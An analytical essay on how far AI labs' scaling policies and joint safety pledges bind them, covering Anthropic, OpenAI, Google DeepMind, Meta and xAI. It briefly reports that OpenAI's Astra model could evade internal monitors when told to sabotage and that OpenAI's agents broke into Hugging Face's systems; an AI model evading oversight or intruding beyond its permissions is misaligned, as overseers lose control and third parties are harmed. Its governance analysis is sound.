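Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives two ways to meet the threshold for this row. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms would normally produce a combined ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

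| Clause in the automated-research row | Who must act | Likely bite | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ambitious "moonshot" research on security | Anthropic | Research spending, no set delay | Self-binding |
| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | Anthropic | Staff time, no set delay | Self-binding |
| Assess Claude's behaviour systematically and test the auditing methods | Anthropic | Probably small, given earlier practice | Self-binding |
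| Become better at finding jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters | Anthropic | Research spending, no set delay | Self-binding |
| Publish Risk Reports on all this, with outside review | Anthropic | Disclosure and the cost of review | Self-binding |
| "Broadly expect to lead the industry", without guarantees | Nobody | None | Binds nobody |
| Argue strongly that no user or thief, even a state-backed one, becomes much likelier to cause catastrophe | Every frontier developer | Potentially long delays | Proposed mutual |
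| Argue strongly that malicious insiders gain no significant help | Every frontier developer | Tight limits on staff, including the chief executive | Proposed mutual |
| Argue strongly that the AI itself is unlikely to cause catastrophe | Every frontier developer | Potentially long delays | Proposed mutual |

Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its restrictions. Its recommendations to the industry count as "proposed mutual" because it thinks the best way to implement them is for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers.

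The five self-binding clauses are weaker than the words "we will" suggest. The first four correspond to goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as public but "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change these goals, but it publishes the changes and keeps the old versions online. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its jailbreak goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounty results. It already had "a technical path in mind" when it set the goal, so the goal may have sped up the work rather than caused it.

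None of Anthropic's commitments for itself requires it to hold back a model. The demanding requirements are in its advice to the industry. One is security at roughly RAND's SL4, which would protect model weights from theft by states. The old policy had committed Anthropic itself to that security. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy also required the company to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now recommends a similar "strong argument" to the industry instead of requiring one of itself, and the threshold is much higher.

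*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document that Anthropic filed on November 10, in which the company said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and had not observed the doubling in current ones. METR had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

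### What Appendix A adds

In Appendix A, Anthropic commits to following some of its own advice under three scenarios that depend on competitors. In the first two, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | Evidence required | Does delay follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
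| Competitors with strong safeguards | "Strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until Anthropic at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor with a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that a competitor's measure is significantly better than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Not necessarily, but Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it |

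Anthropic judges the evidence in all three. It warns that it will often lack the information to be sure which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decides how to interpret the text. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

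All of the commitments depend on what Anthropic's competitors are doing, and they leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one of the competitors has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and it can't say that every competitor is careful, so neither of the scenarios that require delay applies. The gap is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks pausing alone in such a race would do harm. But a close race with at least one careless lab is also likely, and restraint may matter most in that situation.

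The appendix also changes Anthropic's default when it doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under the October 2024 policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. It now starts from a lower level and adds more if it has good evidence that competitors are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund described this as a change of baseline. If competitors keep their safety work secret, the default therefore shifts from waiting towards going ahead.

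The appendix takes its definition of "highly capable" from the table, so changing the threshold there also changes when Anthropic might have to delay. In July, Anthropic specified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while some other obstacle slowed it down. In its November filing, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. But the scenario in which Anthropic leads also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". If the expected models are close, the first half of that scenario may already hold, and whether the full scenario applies depends on how far behind competitors are.

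Anthropic can still pause when no scenario applies, as it spelled out in version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on November 30 the company announced a six-week delay to the release of its latest model. But the freedom to pause does not constrain Anthropic, because the company would have it without any policy.

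### When a conditional promise helps

The case for promises like those in Appendix A depends on what each lab would gain by breaking them. In a simple example, two labs, A and B, can each either continue or pause until their safeguards are ready. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting both profit and safety, with A's number first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
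|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by pausing if B pauses, because 4 is more than 3, and by continuing if B continues, because 2 is more than 0. The same is true for B. Both labs would most like to pause together, but each is afraid of pausing alone.

If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, A gets 4*q* on average by pausing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) by continuing, so pausing is better only if *q* is above two thirds. Two labs that each give the other an even chance of pausing will therefore both continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 4. If each lab promises to pause as long as the other does, and each can check that the other has paused, their confidence can rise above two thirds, and then neither has a reason to cheat.

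Now suppose that continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a few months without competition would secure the market.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each lab now gains by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 2, although both would still prefer to pause and get 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A conditional promise doesn't solve it, because once B has paused, A can get 5 by breaking its word, and B can work this out in advance. Even with perfect monitoring, B would only learn that A had cheated, so the labs also need a penalty. If a lab loses 2 for continuing while the other pauses, its 5 becomes 3, and the labs are back in the first table, where promises can work. A law could impose such a penalty, and so could the prospect of retaliation if the labs expect to face the same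 choice many times.

Anthropic's argument fits a mixture of the two tables, in which Anthropic would pause if it were sure the others would too, but at least one competitor would continue regardless. Anthropic's best choice is then to continue too. One such competitor is enough to prevent a joint pause, which may be why Appendix A calls for evidence about every competitor.

The tables also show what Anthropic may have lost. If both labs are in the situation of the first table and A credibly commits to pause no matter what, B's best response is to pause too. The unconditional promise works better than the conditional one here because neither lab has to wait for the other. So dropping the old promise was harmless only if some competitor would have ignored a pause, or if nobody believed the promise. Anthropic's announcement cites the political climate and the difficulty of the higher safeguards,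 but gives no evidence about how a competitor would respond if it believed Anthropic would pause.

It's also unclear how much Anthropic would value a joint pause. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he wanted to slow down. On that view, a pause that binds only American labs could be worth much less than 4 to Anthropic, and a short delay to finish some safeguards could be worth more than a general halt.

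### Marginal risk and who must approve it

The policy also covers the case where Anthropic believes that AI has become dangerous across the industry and still wants to go ahead. Anthropic would probably argue from marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what other developers' models already create.

Anthropic must then explain itself in its Risk Report, a public assessment that it produces every three to six months. If it relies even partly on marginal risk, the report has to cover four matters:

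- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report by themselves. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve the report too. This gives more people a chance to refuse, but they all belong to Anthropic's own governance, and the policy doesn't define "major".

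One objection is that every lab can make the same argument. Suppose five labs each sell a model that could help a terrorist build a certain weapon, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% as long as any of the models is available. Each lab can truthfully report that withdrawing its model would leave the risk at 10%, so its marginal risk is zero. All five keep selling, although they could remove the entire 10% if they all withdrew their models.

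This argument is much weaker when each model adds a separate danger. If each of the five models has an independent 2% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one lab withdraws its model, the total falls to about 7.8%, a drop of 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly all of the 2% risk from that model. Pointing to competitors is therefore a more plausible defence when the danger comes from terrorists, who could switch to another model, than when the model might go wrong by itself. A board member who has to approve a Risk Report could reasonably ask which kind of danger it describes.

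Williams and Freund saw a related problem in the old policy. If Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The new policy hasn't removed that incentive, because the company may still need the argument to proceed, but it does require Anthropic to publish more of the reasoning.

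### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described Anthropic's policy change as dropping a pledge. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, later included the abandoned commitment to slow or stop development among nine complaints about the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility and that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety elsewhere.

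Some of the anger was about what Anthropic's staff had told people in private. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that employees had, in almost every conversation about the policy, contrasted it with vaguer promises and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. Another commenter, under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty beforehand.

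Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, wrote the post. He expected people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones, but he admitted that it had been easy to get a different impression.

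He is right about the exception, but Anthropic itself wrote in version 3.0 that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with a clause that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer did not match them, and it makes it harder to blame readers for misunderstanding the promise.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew its promise instead of breaking it. It published the new text and its reasons, and it says it acted before its models reached the levels that require safeguards it might be unable to provide. This distinction matters somewhat, because a lab that changes its policy openly gives critics a chance to object before anything dangerous happens. It matters less to anyone who had relied on the promise, because the promise mattered only once pausing became difficult, and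 Anthropic withdrew it when that seemed to be approaching.

Williams and Freund, giving their own views and not GovAI's, disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't provoke the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Still, they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment the company would not keep. Anthropic had left its existing safeguards in place, and no other frontier company published such structured reasons for proceeding.

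There is some evidence that the Risk Reports are a real addition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them. The August report ran to 186 pages, nearly all of them new to him, and disclosed things Anthropic could have kept to itself, "some of it rather alarming". He cautioned that the company might be leaving out the worst without saying so.

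Williams and Freund had the same reservation about a lab setting its own goals and judging its own progress. They thought Anthropic's argument about collective action should lead it to push harder for regulation, and that even without regulation it could have promised more on its own. It could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap, or require the board to sign off before it deploys a model above a certain capability. Neither promise would depend on competitors, and both would be far less burdensome than a pause.

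## How far do other labs' scaling policies bind the labs that wrote them?

OpenAI and Meta have each promised to stop developing a model if it becomes dangerous enough and they lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic now makes such a promise only in scenarios that depend on its competitors. Google DeepMind promises to review a dangerous model before releasing it, and xAI has mostly described what it might do. The differences may be smaller in practice, because each company largely decides for itself when its promise applies and what counts as keeping it. OpenAI had to make those decisions in August 2026, when one of its models seemed to have crossed the company's highest danger threshold.

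### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no real precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

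OpenAI says it won't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them. This is OpenAI's strongest limit on itself, because its own model triggers the halt and the halt could leave an expensive model unfinished.

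Everyone who would have to enforce OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works for the company or sits on its board. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, which can include "accepting any residual risks". He can also decide without the group, though the board may reverse him.

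*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, objected that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". This is a serious problem for the rule about High models, because "sufficiently minimize" might mean a remaining risk of one in a hundred or one in a million. The objection seems to apply less to the promise to halt, since people mostly agree on what halting means.

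### The provision about careless competitors

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does. Another developer might build or release a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may reduce what it requires of itself for that kind of capability, but only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
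- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim

This provision makes OpenAI's rules on safeguards depend on what its rivals do, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Under the provision's conditions, OpenAI must still have safeguards even if a competitor is careless, and it can't lower them in secret.

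The condition about overall risk could be strict or lenient, depending on how attackers behave, which OpenAI would estimate itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor's safeguards stop 40% of the people who try to misuse its model, while OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI then lowers its figure to 50%, still above the competitor's. If attackers try both models, and success with one is independent of success with the other, the share who get help from at least one model rises from 62% (1 − 0.4 × 0.95) to 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). OpenAI could hardly say that the overall risk had not increased. But if everyone who can get past OpenAI's safeguards can also get past the competitor's, the share is 60% both before and after, and the change is allowed.

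Keeping a lab's standards above the careless developer's prevents a spiral in which each lab undercuts the last. But if every lab adopted the same clause and settled just above the least careful lab, that lab would still set the level for everyone. Stelling and colleagues similarly worried that companies measuring risk relative to their competitors could collectively weaken standards over time.

OpenAI also takes competitors into account when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the three conditions don't apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it.

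### Did OpenAI halt Astra?

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model can reach this threshold, for example, by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was introducing stricter security controls and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

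OpenAI did not fully halt Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI as slowing development, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". By August 18, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks were still paused. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and it released the model two days later.

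Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what it meant by specifying safeguards. On a generous reading, it specified them when it introduced the new controls, so the halt ended almost as soon as it began. On a stricter reading, the safeguards belonged in the framework, where outsiders could have compared them with what OpenAI did. The framework's appendix gives examples only for the High threshold. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it sixteen days before Astra's release. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, so it didn't strictly break its word by missing it, but it left outsiders without a standard for judging Astra.

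OpenAI presents the episode as an example of its policy working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and that these now sufficiently minimize the risk. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. A more cautious company could have interpreted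 "sufficiently minimize" the same way and still decided to wait, given the same evidence.

The restraint delayed OpenAI's training and required more computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on OpenAI's latest models meant for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. The new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed to run.

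Not all of these measures show that the framework binds OpenAI. OpenAI says it began the two-week pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, in an incident that did not involve Astra. It would presumably have had to secure its training environments after that even without the framework. The Critical threshold better explains the measures OpenAI added on August 7, such as monitoring every use of Astra with tools and pausing work on the model that failed the stricter controls.

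In another dispute that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI responded that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, disbanding the team would not obviously have breached the framework, which gives the main decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. But it could have left fewer people to do the testing those decisions depend on.

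In 2025, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings under the framework with each frontier release, a narrower promise that anyone could check much more easily. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's tests and safeguards, on the day it released the model.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It doesn't say who should require the documentation or from whom. Under the six-step method, the sentence binds nobody yet, though OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

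### What Google DeepMind thinks everyone must do

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. Before Google releases such a model to outsiders, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google must also write a safety case that others can assess, arguing that it has reduced the severe risks enough.

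This is the clause that binds Google most, but it mainly requires Google to hold a review. Google doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or say who makes up the governance function. It also doesn't require these protections against misuse while it is still developing a model, a stage at which OpenAI promised to stop. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomed its stronger security but called the governance section "thin" and criticised its reliance on internal judgement.

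Google considers competitors' models in its ordinary assessment. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, it does not make this conditional on confirming the facts or announcing the adjustment. But Google lists this factor only for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and omits it when assessing safeguards for models that might escape human control or speed up AI research. This limit is sensible, since competitors' releases are a weak defence for a model that might go wrong by itself. OpenAI's provision covers all three of its categories, including self-improvement, and relies on the condition about overall risk to rule out the bad cases.

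Google is most explicit about its competitors when it discusses security against theft. It says that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the industry applies them broadly, and that its own adoption of them would work "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends a standard slightly above RAND's SL2 for models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, and SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It recommends SL4 for a model that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at similar cost, but adds that the field "as a whole" must take this on.

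Google gives the condition under which SL4 would be effective, but doesn't promise to protect the model at SL4 once every other frontier lab does, so this is not a rival-conditional commitment. In Appendix A, Anthropic at least says what it will do if its competitors prove careful. Google can also let its own models pass without the recommended level if it judges their existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

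Google's argument is strong when several labs have equally capable models, because better security at one lab achieves little if thieves can steal another lab's weights. The argument is weaker for the first lab to develop such a model, because until others catch up, thieves can't steal an equivalent one elsewhere. A lab that waits for the whole field to adopt SL4 could therefore be least protected when its security matters most. Google's framework makes no exception for the period before other labs catch up.

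### Meta and xAI

METR quoted OpenAI's and Meta's policies in December 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered chemical, biological and cyber risks. In it, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if it found that a model had reached the critical threshold and that it could not mitigate the risk. This is as plain as OpenAI's promise to halt, but unlike OpenAI, Meta didn't limit the promise to the time needed to write a new standard. The framework still left Meta room to judge whether a risk could be mitigated. It also had no threshold for automating AI research, so a model could become very capable at that without triggering the clause.

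Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If "uniquely" means that no other lab's model gives the same help, a competitor could keep Meta's model from meeting the threshold by releasing one that does. Meta's promise to stop would then depend on what its rivals release, even though it doesn't mention them.

xAI's Risk Management Framework outlined "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". METR noted that xAI, unlike most developers, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, which should make a policy easier to check. But a company that says it "may" use a threshold hasn't promised to respect it, however exact the number is.

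METR surveyed AI companies' policies for nine elements, including security for model weights and a schedule for testing. It found all nine in the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and six in xAI's. xAI's policy had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and METR did not list xAI among the companies that committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests or to saying how often they would test. METR counted an element as present even if the company could easily escape it, so the survey is a better measure of what a policy covers than of how strictly it binds the company.

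The table applies the six-step method to the main clauses. The wording for Meta and xAI is from December 2025.

| Lab | Clause | Way out | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI decides what counts as specifying them, and its leadership can accept remaining risks | Self-binding |
| OpenAI | Keep the required level of safeguards unless a competitor has a dangerous model without comparable ones | Three conditions, including public acknowledgement | Rival-conditional |
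| OpenAI | OpenAI "and other labs" should contribute to the field's work on safety | None needed | Binds nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Review a dangerous model before external release and find the risk "acceptable" | Google decides what is acceptable | Self-binding, mainly as to procedure |
| Google DeepMind | Count security as adequate if it matches that of similar models | Google can find it adequate on other grounds | Rival-conditional |
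| Google DeepMind | The field "as a whole" should protect models that automate AI research at SL4 | Google makes no promise to do so itself | Proposed mutual |
| Meta | "Stop development" of a critical model if Meta can't mitigate the risk | Meta judges whether it can | Self-binding, or rival-conditional if "uniquely" takes in other labs' models |
| xAI | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | The word "may" | Binds nobody |

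All of these companies can also rewrite their policies. OpenAI and Google each promise to review theirs at least once a year.

### What the SaferAI scores measure

Stelling and colleagues graded each of the twelve frameworks in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The study came out before Anthropic and Google revised their policies in 2026, so their scores are for earlier versions.

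A low percentage is not very informative by itself, because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their rules, and perhaps no AI company could reach 100% today. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Each of those practices is already in some company's policy, which makes it harder to argue that the stronger commitments are impractical.

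The researchers found that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do, judge whether its plans were adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of it would be too high. If OpenAI estimated that releasing a model carried a 1% chance per year of causing such harm, nobody could tell from the framework whether the release would be a breach. With a limit of 0.1%, the release would clearly be a breach, and any dispute would be about whether the estimate was sound.

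The study also found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific over time without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible adaptation when there is no log of changes. OpenAI did include a log in 2025, so readers can see, for example, that the company would stop treating AI persuasion as a risk under the framework and would give less priority to safety drills.

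### Does an immature science excuse vague promises?

Google defends its flexibility by saying that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. It also says it can't always know in advance which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier. Microsoft gave a similar reason for using qualitative thresholds in the policy that METR quoted. Stelling and colleagues accepted that low scores might be natural in such a young field, and that discretion might be pragmatic.

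A detailed list of safeguards from April 2025 would probably have suited Astra poorly. OpenAI now scans a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, and it refined much of this only after the Hugging Face incident. If the company had fixed the details in advance, it might have had to choose between following an outdated rule and breaking its commitment.

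The defence works less well for governance, because a lab doesn't need new science to say who can veto a release. The gap between best and typical practice was largest there. The highest scores added up to 75%, but the median company got 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. One explanation the researchers suggest is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas analysing the risks of frontier AI may require methods that don't exist yet.

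A lab could also make firm promises about procedure while leaving the technical content open. OpenAI, for instance, could promise to publish its standard for a Critical model at least 30 days before resuming the model's development. Outsiders could immediately check whether OpenAI had met the deadline, and they could dispute the standard's content before development resumed.

In 2025, OpenAI didn't know what safeguards would make a Critical model safe, so it promised to halt until it did. It could make that promise without mature science, but the promise needed a clear rule about who decides when the company has learned enough, and OpenAI left that decision to itself.

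## Do jointly signed pledges change what the signatories do?

Joint pledges that named a specific action and a date, such as publishing a policy by a certain summit, seem to have changed what some companies do. There is little evidence that any of the three main pledges since 2023 has kept a dangerous model off the market. A single company can't weaken a joint pledge the way it can weaken its own scaling policy, but a pledge that many competitors will sign tends to include much that most of them already do.

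### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed the White House commitments, Apple became the sixteenth. The signatories made eight promises, which they intended to keep until regulations covering the same issues came into force. One was to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The table sorts the promises by the six-step method. The last column shows the 16 companies' average score, which Wang and colleagues based on public evidence up to the end of 2024.

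| Promise | What it probably added in 2023 | Class | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders | Little at labs that already did so, more elsewhere | Mutual | 35% |
| Share information about risks and join a forum for this | A new industry forum | Mutual | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Little, since companies already guard trade secrets | Mutual | 17% or 23% |
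| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Bug bounties that also cover AI | Mutual | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | New technical tools | Mutual | 92% |
| Report models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | Some extra disclosure | Mutual | 64% |
| Study risks to society and empower safety teams | Nothing definite | Binds nobody | 55% |
| Support AI research on society's greatest challenges | Nothing definite | Binds nobody | 35% |

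None of these promises required a company to hold back a release. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had agreed to red-team their models without agreeing how the results would affect the decision to deploy them. The companies had also promised to release model weights "only when intended", without saying how a company should decide that. Meta was already letting people download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant, and all of them could sign this wording without changing their practices.

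Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Five days is hardly enough time to organise such a body, so the companies had presumably planned it while negotiating the pledge, and might have launched it anyway. Amazon and Meta joined the following May.

### How well did the companies keep them?

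Wang and colleagues looked for evidence on their 30 indicators by hand and with an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The average final score was 53%.

| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
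| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The study's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but its averages are correct only with the higher scores shown here. Palantir's score also accounts for the study's two different averages for protecting model weights. The average is 23% if Palantir gets full marks, as in the detailed table, and 17% if it gets none, as in the abstract.

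Companies scored highest on average for marking AI-generated content, but that average is misleadingly high. Fourteen companies scored 100%, many of them because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise. Many of those eight follow an industry standard for labelling content, and six sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind it.

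Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know what it can do. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk the pledge listed.

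Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, so some low scores may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of action. A company might have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights, for example. But no company scored any points for helping citizens understand AI, and nondisclosure is an unlikely explanation there because that work would normally be public.

The scorers also had to interpret vague wording. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and called this substantial agreement. But if both gave points about as often as the final scores did, they would have agreed on about 50% of pairs by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be roughly 0.51, which is only "moderate" on the usual scale. The scorers also credited useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example,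 got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The larger difficulty is that the study has no scores from early 2023, before the companies signed, or from similar companies that never signed, so it can't show how much the pledge changed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else, but that gap doesn't show that membership helps. The members were also the biggest developers of advanced models and had more staff to test and document them. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signatories scored better because the promises already suited their business.

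### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risks from its models would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below the thresholds. It also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

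These clauses are mutual because every signatory accepted the same duties. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise not to develop a dangerous model can restrict one signatory far more than another. The deadline was the same for everyone, and outsiders could easily check whether each company met it.

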